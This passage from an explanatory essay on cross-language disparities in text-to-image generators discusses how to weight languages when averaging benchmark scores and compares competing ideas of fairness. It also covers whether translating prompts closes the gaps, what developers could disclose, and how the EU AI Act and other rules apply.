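Weighting by speakers reflects how many people a gap could affect, but it gives small languages almost no influence on the result. Hindi and Arabic have 83% of the total weight here, and Danish has 0.6%. Raising the Hindi score by one point would add 0.50 to the weighted average, while raising the Danish score by one point would add 0.006. Equal weighting, however, ignores how many people speak each language. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) reports that Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about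 31 million. A count that weights languages equally would show no disparity between them.

The choice of weights also affects which languages a developer would improve first. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting by speakers favours languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have fairly good technology. Equal weighting favours small and often endangered languages such as North Sámi. Intermediate values of τ favour languages like Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor technology. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark for language technology, reports both the speaker-weighted and equally weighted averages, along with a separate measure of how evenly performance is spread.

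*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) measures inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all languages have the same score and approaches 1 if one language accounts for all the performance. Like zero variance, a coefficient of 0 doesn't mean the results are good, because a generator that failed equally in every language would also score 0.

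The number of speakers is also a poor estimate of how many people write prompts in a language. Counting second-language speakers of French would bring its total to about 300 million and raise the weighted average to 12.5, with the other counts unchanged. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity, most participants whose primary language was Hindi reported using AI in English. If 60% of Hindi speakers used image generators in English and got the English score of 27.06, the average across all speakers would rise from 9.8 to 15.8, even though the model had not changed and many of those Hindi speakers had switched only because it failed in Hindi.

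The most useful summary for a developer choosing between models is therefore the full list of scores by language, along with the speaker-weighted average and the lowest score. This summary still leaves out how much scores vary between prompts, which a user would want to know. An average of 19 for Romanian could mean that most images are mediocre or that some are excellent and others useless.

### Three ideas of equal treatment

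Under all these measures, a higher score counts as better in every language, but people disagree about what a generator should produce when two users make the same request in different languages.

One possible goal is for a generator to produce identical images whatever the language of the prompt. This would treat the same request in the same way and prevent the generator from basing people's appearance on the language used. It is also easy to test. Derakhshani and colleagues propose a measure, cross-lingual consistency, that compares the vectors of images generated from translations of one prompt. But identical images can all be wrong, or all reflect the habits of English-language websites. The measure could also penalise a generator for capturing the conviviality in the Dutch word "gezellig", because the image might then differ from the one for "cosy". Yet Derakhshani and colleagues developed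 their model partly to preserve such meanings.

Individual fairness, which means treating similar inputs similarly, does not guarantee equally good results across languages. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) found that a multilingual CLIP could treat similar captions similarly and still match images with texts less accurately in some languages than in others.

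Another goal is equal faithfulness with room for local variation. A generator would have to show what the prompt specifies equally reliably in every language, but other details could differ. A Hindi prompt for a family breakfast would have to produce a family and a breakfast, but the food might be parathas instead of pancakes. This respects the user's instructions without imposing one country's habits on everyone. But someone has to decide which variations are welcome, and that is hardest for languages spoken in many countries. According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, researchers should make these decisions with the communities shown in the images.

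A developer could instead aim for equal user satisfaction. People use image generators to get pictures they are happy with, and their ratings can reflect things that a CLIP score misses, such as wasted time or an insulting stereotype. But satisfaction depends on expectations. Someone used to failures in their own language may be pleased with a result that an English speaker would reject. Users may also overlook missing content, as participants in Simonen and colleagues' study did when an image lacked the raven its prompt asked for. And the least satisfied users may have stopped using the generator before anyone asked for their ratings.

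Equal faithfulness is the strongest candidate for first priority, because a picture without the requested teddy bears fails on almost any view of fairness. Researchers can also measure it by using the same prompts in different languages and asking yes-or-no questions about the images. Satisfaction surveys could then help determine how much local variation people want. Identical images are still a sensible goal when the right answer doesn't depend on culture, as with a diagram of the human heart.

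### Whether translation already serves most users

The low *PaMuk-Bench* scores for Hindi come from open models that received the prompts untranslated. A customer of a commercial service that translates Hindi into English may get much better images, since translation closed most of the gap in tests by Xing and colleagues. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez recommended translating prompts in 2022. Translation lets developers train on a smaller set of captions, and the generator benefits whenever translation software improves. The participants in Montréal also asked for automatic translation between French and English that would preserve local names.

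This is a good reason not to treat benchmark gaps as a measure of harm to everyone who speaks a language. But "most users" is also a speaker-weighted standard, so small languages have little effect on it. If a service based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 translated only Hindi and Arabic prompts, and both languages then reached the French score of 25.08, the speaker-weighted average would rise from 9.8 to 24.8, or 92% of the English score. Danish and Romanian speakers would gain nothing.

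Translation also helps least where the translator has little data. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez warn that minority languages would remain "somewhat lost in translation", because image generators could perform only as well in them as the translation allows. Better translation also doesn't stop a model that rewrites prompts from adding stereotypes. Translation is therefore a convincing answer to language bias for widely spoken languages on services that translate them well, but not in general.

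### What developers could disclose and what the law requires

Users can't easily tell which of these situations they are in. A list of supported languages helps a little, but "supported" may mean that the service accepts prompts in a language, that it translates them, or that the developer has tested the results. A more informative entry, with invented numbers, might read "Swahili: translated into English; passed 81% of checks on 1,000 prompts, compared with 95% in English." Developers could also publish how often they refuse prompts in each language.

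Publishing detailed results is feasible, as Lee and colleagues showed by releasing the images and human ratings from their tests of 26 models. Commercial systems are harder to examine from outside. The three systems in the prompt-revision study made their rewritten prompts available to software developers, but such systems typically don't show them to website users. The researchers had also planned to include xAI's system, but the company withdrew access to its rewritten prompts. Showing every user the final prompt, with a translation into their own language, would let them catch some errors before paying for an image.

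Existing law does little to address unequal performance across languages. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their accuracy and, where appropriate, their performance for the specific groups on whom customers use them. The high-risk categories include uses in hiring and policing, but not ordinary image generation. For image generators, the Act mainly requires providers to mark the output as AI-generated. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content, which would be a natural place to report the share of captions in each language. None of these duties sets a minimum image quality for prompts in Finnish or Romanian.

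Language laws can apply to text-to-image models. Quebec's Charter of the French Language gives consumers the right to be served in French, but it sets no standard for how closely an image must match a French prompt. In the United States, the standards institute NIST listed performance differences between languages among the risks in its voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI.

Buyers can set stricter conditions than the law does. Before a bilingual city uses an image generator in a public consultation, it could require the supplier to run the same prompts in both languages and have residents check the results.
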